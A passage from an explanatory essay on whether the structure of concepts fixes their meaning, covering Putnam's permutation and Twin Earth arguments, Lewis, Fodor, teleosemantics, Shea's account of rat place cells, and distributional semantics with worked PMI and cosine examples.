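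The same holds for every other sentence in the language. Let π(x) be the thing that replaces x. We made the new range of each predicate by applying π to everything in the old range, and π never replaces two different things with the same thing. So x is in the old range exactly when π(x) is in the new one, and every simple sentence keeps its truth value. This also works for predicates such as "chases", which apply to pairs. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "or" keep their truth values too, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. "Every" and "some" concern the whole collection of objects, which contains the same three things after the shuffle, so "Every dog chases something" is still true.

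Three objects can be rearranged in five ways, and ten objects in 3,628,799 ways, not counting the original arrangement. We can also replace the objects with entirely new ones, as Newman did. Khlentzos (2025), in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, reinterprets three sentences about sprinters so that they are true of the numbers 3, 4 and 5. A predicate that was true of two of the sprinters now applies to the odd numbers.

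Button concludes that settling the truth value of every sentence in a language would not settle what its words refer to. The argument also applies to conceptual roles. Suppose the role of "dog" consists of the sentences containing it that a person accepts and the inferences she draws with it. She could accept the same sentences and draw the same inferences under all six interpretations, and her inferences would preserve truth under each.

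In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam tried to show that the interpretations can agree about every possible situation, including those where the cat has run away, and not just about how things actually are. He invented two words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", whose referents depend on the situation. Where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" applies to cherries and "mat\*" to trees. Where some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" applies to cats and "mat\*" to mats. In every other situation, "cat\*" applies to cherries and "mat\*" to quarks. "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is then true in exactly the same situations as "A cat is on a mat", since no cherry is ever on a quark. Yet in the actual world, which has both cats on mats and cherries on trees, "cat\*" refers to cherries.

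Names are harder to reinterpret in this way. Button reports an objection by Vann McGee, who holds that a name must stand for the same individual in every situation where that individual exists. If we use a different shuffle for each situation, the name will not always stand for the same thing. We can't always use a single shuffle, because different situations contain different things. McGee's requirement rules out many strange interpretations, but it is itself about what names stand for, so a structuralist would still have to say what makes a person's words obey it.

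### Quine's rabbits

The American philosopher W. V. Quine had already reached a similar conclusion, known as the inscrutability of reference. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language exclaim "Gavagai!" as a rabbit hops past. The word might refer to rabbits, attached parts of rabbits, or brief stages in a rabbit's life. Whenever the linguist points at one of these and asks "Gavagai?", she also points at the other two, so she cannot tell from the speaker's answers which one the word refers to.

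According to Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Quine's favourite argument was closer to Putnam's. It uses a proxy function, a rule that replaces each object with another and never uses the same replacement twice. For instance, we could replace each thing with the rest of the universe. "Rex" would then stand for everything except Rex, and "is a dog" would apply to anything that is the universe minus a dog, so "Rex is a dog" would still be true.

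Quine and Putnam drew different lessons. Quine accepted that it makes sense to ask what a word refers to only relative to some background language. Button stresses that Putnam didn't believe that our words lack definite reference. Putnam thought the absurdity of that conclusion counted against the picture of language that led to it, in which some relation is needed to tie words to a fully independent world.

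Putnam also pointed out a consequence for psychology. Many cognitive scientists suppose that the brain computes in an inner language, with programs that determine how each symbol affects the others. Such programs deal only with what is inside the brain. If a symbol's meaning consists in how the programs use it, Putnam asked, how does the symbol come to apply to external things? Structuralism faces the same question about positions in a space of concepts.

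### Natural relations

The shuffle works only because we move the predicates along with the names. If "is a dog" still applies to the dog, then "Rex is a dog" becomes false once "Rex" stands for the cat. So to rule out the shuffle, it would help to have a reason why words should stand for some properties and relations and not others.

Rudolf Carnap looked for such a reason in *The Logical Structure of the World*, which also appeared in 1928. He wanted to define every concept of science in terms of structure, starting from a single relation that holds between two of a person's momentary experiences when she remembers that one is similar to the other. As a last step, he hoped to define even this relation by its structure. But he saw that shuffling the experiences would produce other relations with the same structure. He therefore limited the definition to what he called "founded" relations,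 which, unlike arbitrary lists of pairs, correspond to something a person can experience.

This excludes "remove", but it may not exclude the relation between the tags, which anyone can read. Carnap suggested that "founded" might count as a basic concept of logic, so that his definitions would still use only logic and structure. But a founded relation and an arbitrary one can have the same structure, so structure alone can't distinguish them.

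David Lewis drew a similar line, but in the world instead of in experience. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) held that only a small minority of classes of things correspond to objective similarities and differences. He thought these natural classes make better referents than arbitrary ones, and that naturalness comes in degrees. The silver things form a more natural class than the metal things, and the metal things a more natural class than the green things. The class made up of the cat and the truck, which "is an animal" picks out on the shuffled interpretation, would rank low in naturalness. According to Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making our beliefs true and assigning natural referents. We can therefore be wrong, because the interpretation that makes the most of our beliefs true may use such unnatural classes that a different interpretation is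 correct.

Swapping the referents of "cat" and "dog" shows why Lewis has to consider the whole language together. Cats and dogs are both natural classes, so neither word's new referent is a problem on its own. But other words have to change too, and some of their new meanings are unnatural. To keep "most dogs are heavier than most cats" true, "heavier than" must now relate cats to dogs according to the weights of the animals they have replaced, which is a very unnatural relation.

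Lewis's solution requires the world itself to be divided in this way. Van Fraassen, in his own *Putnam's Paradox*, describes this as a commitment to a difference between natural and arbitrary classes, in addition to the existence of classes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* records the sceptical view that what we call natural properties merely reflect our interests and purposes. Button adds that it's rather mysterious how anyone could determine how natural a property is, and that two quite different sets of natural properties might describe the world equally well. J. R. G. Williams (2005) argues that the proposal is well motivated but has severe limitations.

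Lewis admitted that rabbits seem only a little more natural than parts or stages of rabbits, if at all, and accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. What a small similarity structure is about also remains indeterminate. The distances among dog, wolf, cat and truck could equally well be distances among violin, viola, cello and drum kit, and similarities among instruments are hardly less natural than similarities among animals. A structure with thousands of concepts might have only one natural interpretation, but finding out would require some knowledge of the world.

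### Causes and "just more theory"

Most people would say that "cat" refers to cats because people use the word in response to cats. A theory of reference can therefore require words to have the right causal connections with what they stand for. The shuffled interpretations usually fail this requirement. Button remarks that on a shuffled interpretation, "cat" might refer to a jumble of molecules scattered across space and time, which never caused anyone to say "cat".

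Even if we accept the causal requirement, it can't stop us from shuffling the numbers among themselves, because numbers don't cause anything. It's also hard to say which causes are the right ones. Putnam noted that the main source of our beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks, but the word "electron" doesn't refer to textbooks.

His main reply, however, was that adding a causal theory of reference to our other beliefs is "just adding more theory", and its words can be reinterpreted like any others. Suppose we add the predicate "causes people to say 'Rex'" to our description of the three-object world. On the ordinary interpretation it applies to the dog, and after the shuffle it applies to the cat. "Rex causes people to say 'Rex'" is therefore true on both interpretations, so accepting it doesn't settle whether "Rex" refers to the dog or the cat.

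Lewis answered that this confuses two requirements. The first is that an interpretation should make our causal theory of reference true, which the shuffled interpretation does. The second is that the thing assigned to "Rex" should actually cause people to say "Rex". The shuffled interpretation assigns the cat, and the cat doesn't cause this, whatever the word "causes" stands for. A critic can always ask how the words in that last sentence got their reference. Lewis thought the critic could keep doing this for ever, and that it would show only that the side that is right can't win some debates. He also wondered why Putnam allowed that a supernatural power to grasp objects would solve the problem, since a theory of that power should be just more theory if the theory of causes is.

 

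Putnam's reply does succeed against a structuralist. If only the relations among concepts fix their content, then adding a concept of causation just adds another point to the space, and the larger structure has the same problem. Actual causes can help fix content, but they aren't part of the structure.

Once some words refer to things, structure can still do much to fix what other words refer to. Lewis's example is a detective who introduces the names "Jack the Ripper" and "Jill the Slasher" for whichever two people committed certain murders and were related in a certain way. If exactly one pair fits, both names gain a reference together, although the detective has never met either person. This works because "murder" and the detective's other words already refer to things. Lewis thought descriptions explain much of how words refer, but he denied that all the words in a language could get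 their reference this way at once.

### Twelve ways to turn a colour circle

Even if naturalness or something else settles which relation in the world matters, a structure with symmetries can still fit the world in several ways. For example, six hues can sit at equal intervals round a circle, in the order red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta, with the distance between two hues defined as the angle between them. Neighbours are then 60 degrees apart, and opposites such as red and cyan are 180 degrees apart.

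We can arrange the six hues in 720 ways, and 12 of these preserve every distance. Red can go to any of the six positions, and yellow must stay next to red, so it has two options. The distances then determine where the other hues go, which gives 6 × 2 = 12 arrangements. These 12 symmetries are six rotations, including the one that leaves every hue in place, and six reflections. For example, one reflection keeps red and cyan in place but swaps yellow with magenta and green with blue. Newman described a smaller ring of four people, each acquainted with exactly two of the others, which has 4 × 2 = 8 symmetries by the same reasoning. The four-point example has only one symmetry, which leaves everything in place, because its six distances are all different.

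Natural properties don't help us choose among the twelve arrangements, because rotating the hue circle doesn't change what "60 degrees apart" means, whereas Putnam's shuffle had to give "chases" a strange new meaning. If two people's colour concepts both had this structure, the distances between the concepts would match equally well whether we paired red with red or red with green. The puzzle of the inverted spectrum, in which one person's colour experiences are systematically swapped relative to another's, depends on a symmetry of this kind.

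A small irregularity can remove all the symmetries but one. If we move red ten degrees towards yellow, the gaps on either side of it become 50 and 70 degrees while the others remain at 60, and only the arrangement that leaves every hue in place preserves all the distances. But the other eleven are still nearly right, with no distance off by more than 20 degrees, so noisy measurements could make it hard to tell which is best. A larger number of items does not guarantee a unique match either, because a thousand evenly spaced points on a circle have 2,000 symmetries.

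### Two unlabelled charts

Anyone can match two unlabeled charts of the same island, bay for bay, if the coastline is so irregular that one chart fits over the other in only one way. But we can't tell from the charts where the island is or whether it exists, since both could come from the same novel.

The four-point systems are in the same position. We have measured the distances in both, so Newman's objection doesn't arise when we compare them with each other. Of the 24 ways to pair their points, only one preserves the distances. Suppose, though, that the dog point in each system stands for the teaspoon, the wolf point for the umbrella, the cat point for the brick and the truck point for the harmonica. The distances stay the same, so the same pairing is still the only one that preserves them. If we reinterpreted only one system, that would still be true, but the paired points would stand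 for different things.

Someone with an atlas could try to identify the island by searching for a matching coastline, and with enough detail she would probably succeed. She would be assuming that distances on the chart correspond to distances on the ground. Similarly, if we knew that distances among a person's concepts reflected how alike things look, we could compare those distances with the appearances of actual animals and vehicles, and might find only one good match. That match would be strong evidence of what the concepts are about. But we would need a reason to compare the distances with appearances rather than with numbers on tags, and that reason would have to come from something else, such as how the person acquired the concepts or uses them.

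Researchers who match the concepts of two systems without known pairs compare two sets of distances they have measured themselves. They check whether a match is correct using labels from people who already know which items are about dogs.

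## Could two minds match in structure and still mean different things?

Two thinkers can match in structure and still mean different things, even when we interpret each of them sensibly and rule out far-fetched readings, such as one where someone's concept of a dog stands for a teaspoon. Putnam described such a case in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), and it remains the best-known argument that what goes on inside a thinker does not determine what she is thinking about.

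### Twin Earth

Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like ours. Its inhabitants speak English, and many of them have doubles here. But its rivers contain XYZ instead of H2O. XYZ is Putnam's abbreviation for a very long chemical formula. The liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst. A modern chemist could tell the two liquids apart, so Putnam sets the story in 1750, when nobody on either planet could. Oscar, who lives on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth have the same feelings, the same inner monologue and the same beliefs about what they both call "water".

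Suppose Oscar's concept of water lies 1 from his concept of ice, 3 from milk and 9 from sand. His double's concepts lie at the same distances, and so do all the rest. We can even suppose that only one pairing of their concepts preserves the distances, and that it pairs the two "water" concepts with each other. Even so, Oscar's concept refers to H2O and his double's refers to XYZ. As an argument against structuralism about content, the case runs as follows:

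1. If structure fixes content, then two thinkers whose concepts have the same relations to one another have concepts with the same contents.
2. Oscar's concepts have the same relations to one another as his double's.
3. Oscar's "water" concept refers to H2O, and his double's refers to XYZ.
4. Concepts that refer to different things have different contents.
5. Therefore, structure does not fix content.

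Putnam's argument covers any "narrow" psychological state, meaning one that requires nothing to exist except the thinker. Being jealous of a neighbour is not narrow, because it requires a neighbour. Philosophers had traditionally assumed that knowing what a word means is a narrow state, and that a word's meaning determines what the word applies to. Twin Earth shows that these assumptions can't both be true. The distances among a person's concepts are also narrow, so the argument applies to them.

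A structuralist might deny that the two concepts differ in reference. Perhaps "water" in 1750 applied to any clear, drinkable liquid found in rivers, and so to both H2O and XYZ. Putnam answers by describing how people teach such words. Someone points at a glass and says "this is water", meaning the word to apply to anything that is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. If the glass turns out to contain gin, she takes it back. Finding out whether another sample is the same liquid may take a great deal of science. So a speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have made a mistake, and later chemists could have corrected it without changing the meaning of the word. That seems right, but the argument depends on a judgement about what speakers in 1750 meant, and it has little force for anyone who doesn't share that judgement.

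The story also has a small flaw. Oscar's double can't be an exact physical copy of him if Twin Earth has no water, because more than half of an adult's body is water. Putnam's other examples don't have this problem.

### Aluminium, elms and arthritis

In one of Putnam's Twin Earth examples, molybdenum is as common there as aluminium is here, people make their pans out of it, and the words "aluminium" and "molybdenum" are swapped. An ordinary speaker on either planet can't distinguish the two metals, so she and her double may be in the same psychological state when they say "aluminium", though they refer to different metals. Ordinary speakers rely on metallurgists, who could tell the metals apart on both planets. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He compared such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than to a hammer, which one person can use.

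Another example is awkward for a structuralist even without a second planet. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of each is simply that of a common deciduous tree. If so, the two concepts have the same relations to all his others, and swapping them would change no distances. Yet his word "elm" refers to elms, and if he points at a beech and calls it an elm, he is wrong. The structuralist could include the words themselves in the structure, because Putnam at least knows that "elm" and "beech" are different words. But then he could have a double on a planet where the two words are swapped. The double would have the same structure, words included, and would refer to beeches when he said "elm".

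Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that a thinker's community affects her thoughts as well as her words. His example is a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, for instance that it makes joints stiff. He comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction.

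Burge then asks us to imagine the same man in a different community. His body, his sensations and the words he hears and says are the same as before, up to the moment he tells the doctor his fear. But here doctors also use "arthritis" for various other ailments, and dictionaries define it that way, so the man uses the word correctly. The word does not mean arthritis in this community, the man has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. Burge concludes that the man doesn't believe he has arthritis in his thigh but has a different belief, which may well be true.

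One objection is that the man has his own broader concept in both communities, so he told the first doctor something true. But then we would expect him to say the doctor had misunderstood him. In Burge's story, he instead drops his claim and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh, so he seems to have meant what the doctor meant all along. The example remains controversial. McKinsey argues in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* that both sides have greatly overstated what it shows.

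Putnam summed up his view as "'meanings' just ain't in the head". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* objects that this makes it sound as if the twins differ only in what lies outside them. The reviewer reads Burge as holding that the twins' thoughts themselves differ in sense. On this reading, their meanings are in their heads, but external things help determine which meanings those are. If that is right, it is a mistake to treat the twins as having the same thought about different liquids.

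### What a structuralist can still say

But the twins do seem to share something, since each goes to the same sort of well when he is thirsty and does the same things there. A structuralist can call what they share narrow content, and claim that structure fixes only this. She then rejects, for narrow content, the premise that concepts with different reference must differ in content. The word "I", for example, has the same meaning whoever uses it, but refers to the speaker. In the 1980s Jerry Fodor proposed that narrow content works similarly, as a rule that determines what a concept refers to given the thinker's surroundings. Oscar's rule yields H2O, but would have yielded XYZ if he had grown up on Twin Earth.

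Anyone who takes this view concedes that structure does not fix reference. The view also implies that a thought has no truth value until we specify the thinker's surroundings or, for the man with arthritis, his community. Structure may not fix even the rule. If Oscar's rule picks out the clear, drinkable liquid in his surroundings, then his concepts of clearness and drinking must already connect with the world somehow. Otherwise the rule could just as well pick out teaspoons. The twins do have such connections, because in the story their eyes and tongues respond in the same way. So they share more than the relations among their concepts.

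Putnam doubted that psychologists would gain much by restricting themselves to narrow states. The restriction is worthwhile only if those states explain a good deal on their own, and he thought three centuries of failure were strong evidence that they do not.

Another reply is to accept two kinds of content, as Block did when he separated a concept's role inside the thinker from its connection with the world. The twins behave alike because their concepts have the same inner role, and their words apply to different liquids because their connections with the world differ. On this view, a structural match guarantees at most the inner role, which is only part of a concept's meaning. A two-factor theorist also has to explain why the two factors fit together. Fodor and Lepore asked what would stop a thought from having the inner role of "four is a prime number" and the truth conditions of "water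 is wet". A plausible answer is that people's dealings with water shape their beliefs about it, but then much of the inner structure comes from the connection with the world.

A structuralist could also extend the structure to include the world, as Harman did when he counted seeing and feeding dogs as part of the role of "dog". Philosophers call such roles long-armed. On this view the twins don't have the same structure, because H2O affects one and XYZ affects the other. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, remarks that it would be very hard to say what it is to function as a representation without long-armed roles.

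However, the extended structures can still be isomorphic. Each contains a thinker, a concept and a liquid that causes him to use the concept, and we can pair H2O with XYZ just as we paired the concepts. To count the structures as different, we have to consider what the liquids are, not only how they relate to everything else. This reply keeps the word "structure" but concedes most of the externalist view, since comparing internal distances becomes only part of comparing meanings.

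Frances Egan argues that neuroscientists identify parts of the brain's machinery by the mathematical functions they compute, as Heemskerk (2025) explains in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*. A component that finds edges in an image performs a certain calculation on brightness values. In another setting, it could perform the same calculation, but we would describe what it represents quite differently. Egan concludes that talk of content is a "gloss" that helps readers see why a theory matters, and not part of the theory. Heemskerk replies with Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition. He thinks that in this case, a change in what the states represent would have to change how well the system recognises faces, or how it does so. If Egan is right, the twins can share what matters for explaining how they compute, but sharing a computation doesn't amount to sharing a meaning.

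### Causes that don't count

If meaning depends on a thinker's surroundings, a theory of content has to say which connections to them count. Counting everything that causes a thinker to use a concept gives the right result for Oscar, who has encountered plenty of H2O and no XYZ. But it runs into the disjunction problem. If a woman sees a wolf at dusk and thinks "dog", her concept would mean "dog or wolf", so she would not be mistaken.

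In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed that content depends on what happens while a person learns a concept. On his account, teachers correct a child until only dogs make her think "dog", and this training fixes what the concept stands for. If a wolf later makes her think "dog", she is making an error. Fodor objected that a wolf at dusk would have fooled the child during her training too, so the training shows only that no wolf came along.

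Fodor's own solution was that some causal connections depend on others. Wolves make the woman think "dog" only because dogs do. If dogs stopped having this effect on her, wolves would stop too. But if she got better at recognising wolves, dogs would still make her think "dog". The connection with wolves depends on the connection with dogs, and not the other way round, so her concept stands for dogs.

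This dependence may hold only because the concept already means *dog*, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Twin Earth is another problem for the theory. Oscar can't tell XYZ from H2O, so any change in him that stopped XYZ from making him think "water" would also stop H2O from doing so. Neither connection, then, seems to depend on the other. Fodor can respond by requiring that the liquid has actually caused some of Oscar's thoughts, which makes content depend partly on the past.

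On either theory, the concept's place among other concepts does not help determine its content. The woman's beliefs about fur and barking help her recognise dogs, but someone who recognised them by quite different signs could have a concept with the same content.

### Functions and Swampman

Teleosemantics appeals to biological functions to explain error. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. In 1984 Ruth Millikan applied this idea to representation. In her theory, the content of an inner state depends on how the rest of the animal uses it, and on what had to be true for this use to succeed in the past. When a certain state occurs in a frog's visual system, the frog snaps its tongue. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors when there was a fly in front of them but not when there was a speck of dirt, so the state represents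 a fly, even if specks often cause it. Philosophers still argue about whether "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing" best describes the content. Dretske later gave learning a similar role. If an animal learns to act on an inner state because the state indicates something, then indicating that thing becomes the state's function.

These theories distinguish the twins by their histories, because H2O kept Oscar and his ancestors alive and XYZ did the same for his double. But they also tie accuracy closely to usefulness, which Christopher Peacocke thought was a mistake. Shea discusses Peacocke's example of a creature that takes a predator 30 feet away to be 20 feet away, and so runs faster and survives more often. On Millikan's theory, if that speed is the best one for a predator at 30 feet, then the state means that the predator is 30 feet away, and the creature has made no error. Shea accepts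 this result for a creature that uses the state only to run away. He thinks the intuition that the creature is wrong depends on imagining some other use, such as throwing a stone to land 20 feet away.

The most famous objection comes from a story that Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroying Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes home, appears to recognise Davidson's friends and seems to carry on writing his articles. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts and can't recognise anyone, since he has never met anyone. The case raises the same question as Twin Earth, but here the surroundings are also the same and only the past is different. A structuralist would say that Swampman means what Davidson meant. On a teleosemantic theory, his inner states have no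 functions and hence no content, which many people find hard to believe because he talks so sensibly.

According to Shea, Millikan replies that humans are a biological species, that species are groups with a shared descent, and that Swampman does not belong to ours, so generalisations about human thoughts needn't apply to him. Shea points out that the law of gravity still applies to Swampman, so Millikan has to explain why generalisations about content should depend on ancestry. David Papineau replies that our ordinary notion of content has turned out to involve history, and that we would gain nothing by extending it to swamp creatures because there aren't any.

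Shea adds an argument about two simple machines that come into existence by chance. Catcher reliably moves its hand to catch passing objects, while Misser reliably moves its hand so that they glance off the edge. If success is whatever a machine reliably brings about, then Misser succeeds whenever an object glances off its hand. And if a fault made Catcher behave like Misser, Catcher would be succeeding at a new task rather than failing at the old one. Shea concludes that simple systems like these cannot succeed or fail without some history, so there is nothing for correct or incorrect representation to explain. A little practice with feedback would be enough history.

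This account of the machines is persuasive. But Shea restricts his theory to simple, unconscious processes, and he allows that a swamp human might have thoughts as soon as it appears. His reply therefore leaves open the case of the swamp human, which is what originally made people uneasy.

### How a rat uses a map

Shea's theory also gives structure a larger role than Fodor's does. He starts with tasks that a system performs reliably in a range of conditions because evolution, learning or the system's own survival has reinforced them. Inner states have content when their relations to the world explain how the system performs these tasks. Such relations include correlation, as when a state occurs only when the system is in a certain place, and structural correspondence.

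Suppose V is a relation among inner states and H is a relation among things in the world. They correspond structurally if some function *f* assigns a thing to each state so that, for any states *v* and *w*, V(*v*, *w*) holds exactly when H(*f*(*v*), *f*(*w*)) holds. Such correspondences are easy to find, as Newman's argument would lead us to expect. Shea observes that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping, to the mountains, rivers and settlements of India. The Survey of India was still a great achievement because it produced maps on which distances corresponded to distances on the ground. People can easily use distances on paper, and the distances on the ground mattered to the colonial government.

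Shea therefore also requires that the system's processing be systematically sensitive to V, that H matter for the tasks the system performs, and that the correspondence help to explain directly how the system performs them. When these conditions hold, the fact that V holds between two states represents that H holds between the corresponding things.

His main example is the place cells of rats. Suppose a rat can get from its nest to some food by a short route through one intermediate place, or by a longer route through two. Shea's account of how it chooses has four steps:

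1. As the rat explores, each cell fires in a particular place, and the rat uses this correlation to learn what it can find there.
2. Cells for neighbouring places fire one after another, and this strengthens the connections between them.
3. Before the rat sets off, its cells fire in sequence while it stays where it is. One sequence runs through three cells, from nest to food, and the other through four.
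4. The rat follows the route with the shorter sequence.

The cells are not laid out in the brain like the places in the arena, and their colour and position make no difference to the rat. But whether one cell tends to activate another does make a difference, and it corresponds to whether their places are close together, which matters to a hungry animal. So on Shea's theory, one cell activating another represents that their places are near each other. If someone puts up a wall across the short route overnight, the cells will still fire in the shorter sequence, and this misrepresentation explains why the rat runs into the wall.

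In a rat version of Twin Earth, we train two rats in identical arenas in different cities, and the connections among their place cells happen to match perfectly. Shea's theory implies that their cells represent different places, because what a cell represents depends mainly on which place it correlates with. Once other cells have content, structure can also help determine what a cell represents. Shea imagines adding a cell that never responds to any place but is connected to the rest. It would represent a place through those connections alone, just as an unlabelled dot on a map of England can stand for a particular town because of its position relative to London.

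Shea applies the same conditions to similarity. Distances between patterns of brain activity sometimes mirror similarities among the things a person sees, but this doesn't show that the brain uses those distances for anything. He finds better evidence in a study by Charest and colleagues (2014), where quirks in a person's neural distances predicted quirks in her judgements of how alike objects were. This suggests that people make such judgements by comparing patterns of activity. If they do, and if feedback has trained them to judge correctly, the distance between two patterns represents how similar two objects are. What the patterns correlate with determines which objects they represent.

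### What counts as a structural representation

It is less certain whether rats use a map in this way. In *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity* (2021), Elisabeth Camp asks when using a structural correspondence amounts to having a map, and describes three ways place cells might work. A rat could store a list of pairs of neighbouring places, with each entry like a short sentence. It could run through separate chains of cells, as in the four steps above. Or activity could spread across a single network that represents most of the rat's environment at once. In his reply, Shea agrees with Camp that only the network should be called a map. He counts the chains as structural representations too, but not the list, and he admits that much of the evidence he cites is compatible with the list. John Krakauer, another critic, doubts that the sequences guide the rat's behaviour,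 and Shea grants that the evidence is not yet conclusive.

Honeybees dance to direct other bees to nectar, and similar dances stand for similar directions. A researcher who compared all the dances would find an orderly correspondence with the directions. But a bee follows one dance at a time and never compares it with another. Because bees don't use the relations between dances, Shea denies that those relations represent anything, even though each dance does. The same could be true of the distances between states in a brain or a network, even if they are orderly.

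Paweł Gładziejewski sets different conditions. He requires a single inner object that resembles its target in structure, guides action through that resemblance, can do so when the target is absent, and lets the system detect its own errors. Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that neuroscientists have not observed anything in the brain that meets all four conditions, whether in single neurons, neural maps or spaces of activity. Mamak and Miłkowski reply in *Meaning from matching* (2025) that critics like Facchin concentrate on one resemblance at a time. They think the brain checks many structural correspondences against each other and can detect an error when they conflict.

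Part of the disagreement is about what the notion of structural representation is for. Artiga (2024) explains that its defenders want to identify processes that we can't easily explain without mentioning representations, which is a reason to make the conditions strict. Shea distinguishes what makes something a representation from what makes representation indispensable to an explanation, so he accepts much simpler cases. Facchin notes that the term covers several ideas. Some theorists use a structural match to explain why an inner state represents anything at all, and others use it to explain why the state represents one thing rather than another. A brain state could meet Gładziejewski's conditions and still need a separate theory to explain its particular content.

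The theories also disagree about minds that differ in structure. Suppose two rats live in the same arena and take the same routes to the same food, but one uses Camp's list and the other uses chains of cells. A structuralist must say that their representations differ in content. On Shea's theory, the cells can stand for the same places in both rats, and both rats can represent which places are close together, one through an entry on a list and the other through one cell activating another. The table compares what the theories imply about such cases and about cases like Twin Earth, where the thinkers and their ancestors have always lived in different surroundings.

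| Theory | Same structure, different surroundings | Different structures, same surroundings and use |
|---|---|---|
| Structuralism about content | Same content | Different content |
| Narrow content | Same narrow content, different reference | Narrow content may differ, same reference |
| Two-factor theory | Same inner role, different reference | Different inner roles, same reference |
| Structure extended to the world | Different content | Different content, or similar content if small differences in role are allowed |
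| Fodor's causal theory | Different content | Same content, if the same causal connections depend on each other in the same way |
| Teleosemantics (Millikan, Dretske) | Different content | Same content, if the states have the same functions |
| Shea's theory | Different content, if different things explain each system's success | Same content for matching states, but a relation between states has content only in a system that uses it |

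## What do the statistics of text capture about meaning, and what do they miss?

A computer program that learns only from text has only words to learn from, but it can still work out that "dog" is more like "cat" than like "truck". It relies on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. For example, "dog" and "cat" both fit the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet", as Boleda (2026) points out in *Distributional Semantics*, but "truck" would be odd there.

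### Harris and Firth

In *Distributional Structure*, the linguist Zellig Harris (1954) defined a word's distribution as the sum of its environments, meaning all the arrangements of other words in which it occurs. He compared "oculist", an old word for an eye doctor, with "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". The first two occur in almost the same sentences, except for a few about the words themselves, such as one explaining that "oculist" is just a fancier name for an eye-doctor. "Lawyer" shares some of these environments, but people seldom say that a lawyer examined their eyes. Harris concluded that differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution, so a linguist can estimate how much words differ in meaning by comparing their distributions.

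Harris thought there was more to meaning than distribution. He denied that the structure of a language matches any independent structure of meanings one to one, and he thought nobody could fully define a word's meaning by listing the words that occur with it. The same surrounding words can also hide a difference in meaning. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) quotes his example of "bumped into a pole", which could describe hitting a post or meeting a Polish person.

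In 1957 the British linguist J. R. Firth wrote what became the field's motto: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". One of his examples was "ass", which often turns up in "you silly ass" and "don't be such an ass". Another was "cows", which, unlike "tigresses", tends to appear with "milk". But Firth thought the words that usually accompany a word were only one level of its meaning. A full account would also cover what he called the context of situation, which includes the speakers, what they are doing and the objects around them. Brunila and LaViolette argue that computer scientists who cite Harris and Firth together overlook this difference. Those computer scientists usually build their models from words alone, without the situation.

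### From counts to vectors

The simplest distributional model is a table of counts. Suppose that in a small, invented collection of text, we record which words occur near "dog", "cat" and "truck", and keep only four of those neighbours:

| | the | vet | fur | engine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 90 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| cat | 90 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 100 |
| truck | 180 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
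| Total | 360 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 400 |

Each row is a word vector, an embedding with one axis per neighbour. Researchers usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. We calculate it by multiplying the matching entries, adding the results, and dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For "dog" and "cat" this gives (90 × 90 + 6 × 4 + 4 × 6) / (√8152 × √8152), or 0.9995. But "dog" and "truck" score almost as high, at 0.991, because "the" is so common that its entries far outweigh the others.

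Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the share of all the recorded pairs that consist of a and b, and P(a) and P(b) are the shares that contain each word. We can calculate it for two pairs, using logarithms to base 2:

- For "dog" and "the", P(a, b) is 90/400, or 0.225. P(a)P(b) is 0.25 × 0.9, which is also 0.225. The ratio is 1, so the PMI is 0.
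- For "dog" and "vet", P(a, b) is 6/400, or 0.015. P(a)P(b) is 0.25 × 0.025, or 0.00625. The ratio is 2.4, so the PMI is 1.26.

"The" occurs near "dog" fifteen times as often as "vet" does, but we learn nothing about dogs from it. Vector-space models therefore often give less weight to words that are common everywhere. Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli (2019) write in *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective* that this weighting fits theories in which animals learn how well one thing predicts another, rather than how often the two coincide.

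If we replace the counts with PMI values and use 0 for pairs that never occurred, "dog" becomes (0, 1.26, 0.68, 0), "cat" becomes (0, 0.68, 1.26, 0) and "truck" becomes (0, 0, 0, 1). The cosine is now 0.83 for "dog" and "cat", and 0 for "dog" and "truck".

Two words can have similar vectors even if they never occur together. In an example from Günther and colleagues, "physician" and "doctor" never appear near each other, but both appear near "patient", "hospital" and "medicine" in similar proportions, and the cosine between their vectors is 0.995. When the best of these models are built from large collections of text, their similarities correlate at about 0.8 with people's ratings of word similarity, which is about as well as people agree with one another.

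### Prediction instead of counting

Since about 2013, researchers have usually trained neural networks to predict words instead of counting them. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) describes how this works in word2vec, an influential early program. One version learns to fill in a missing word from the words on either side. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words, the network has 10,000 input units, each connected to perhaps 300 hidden units. After training, the strengths of a word's 300 connections serve as its vector.

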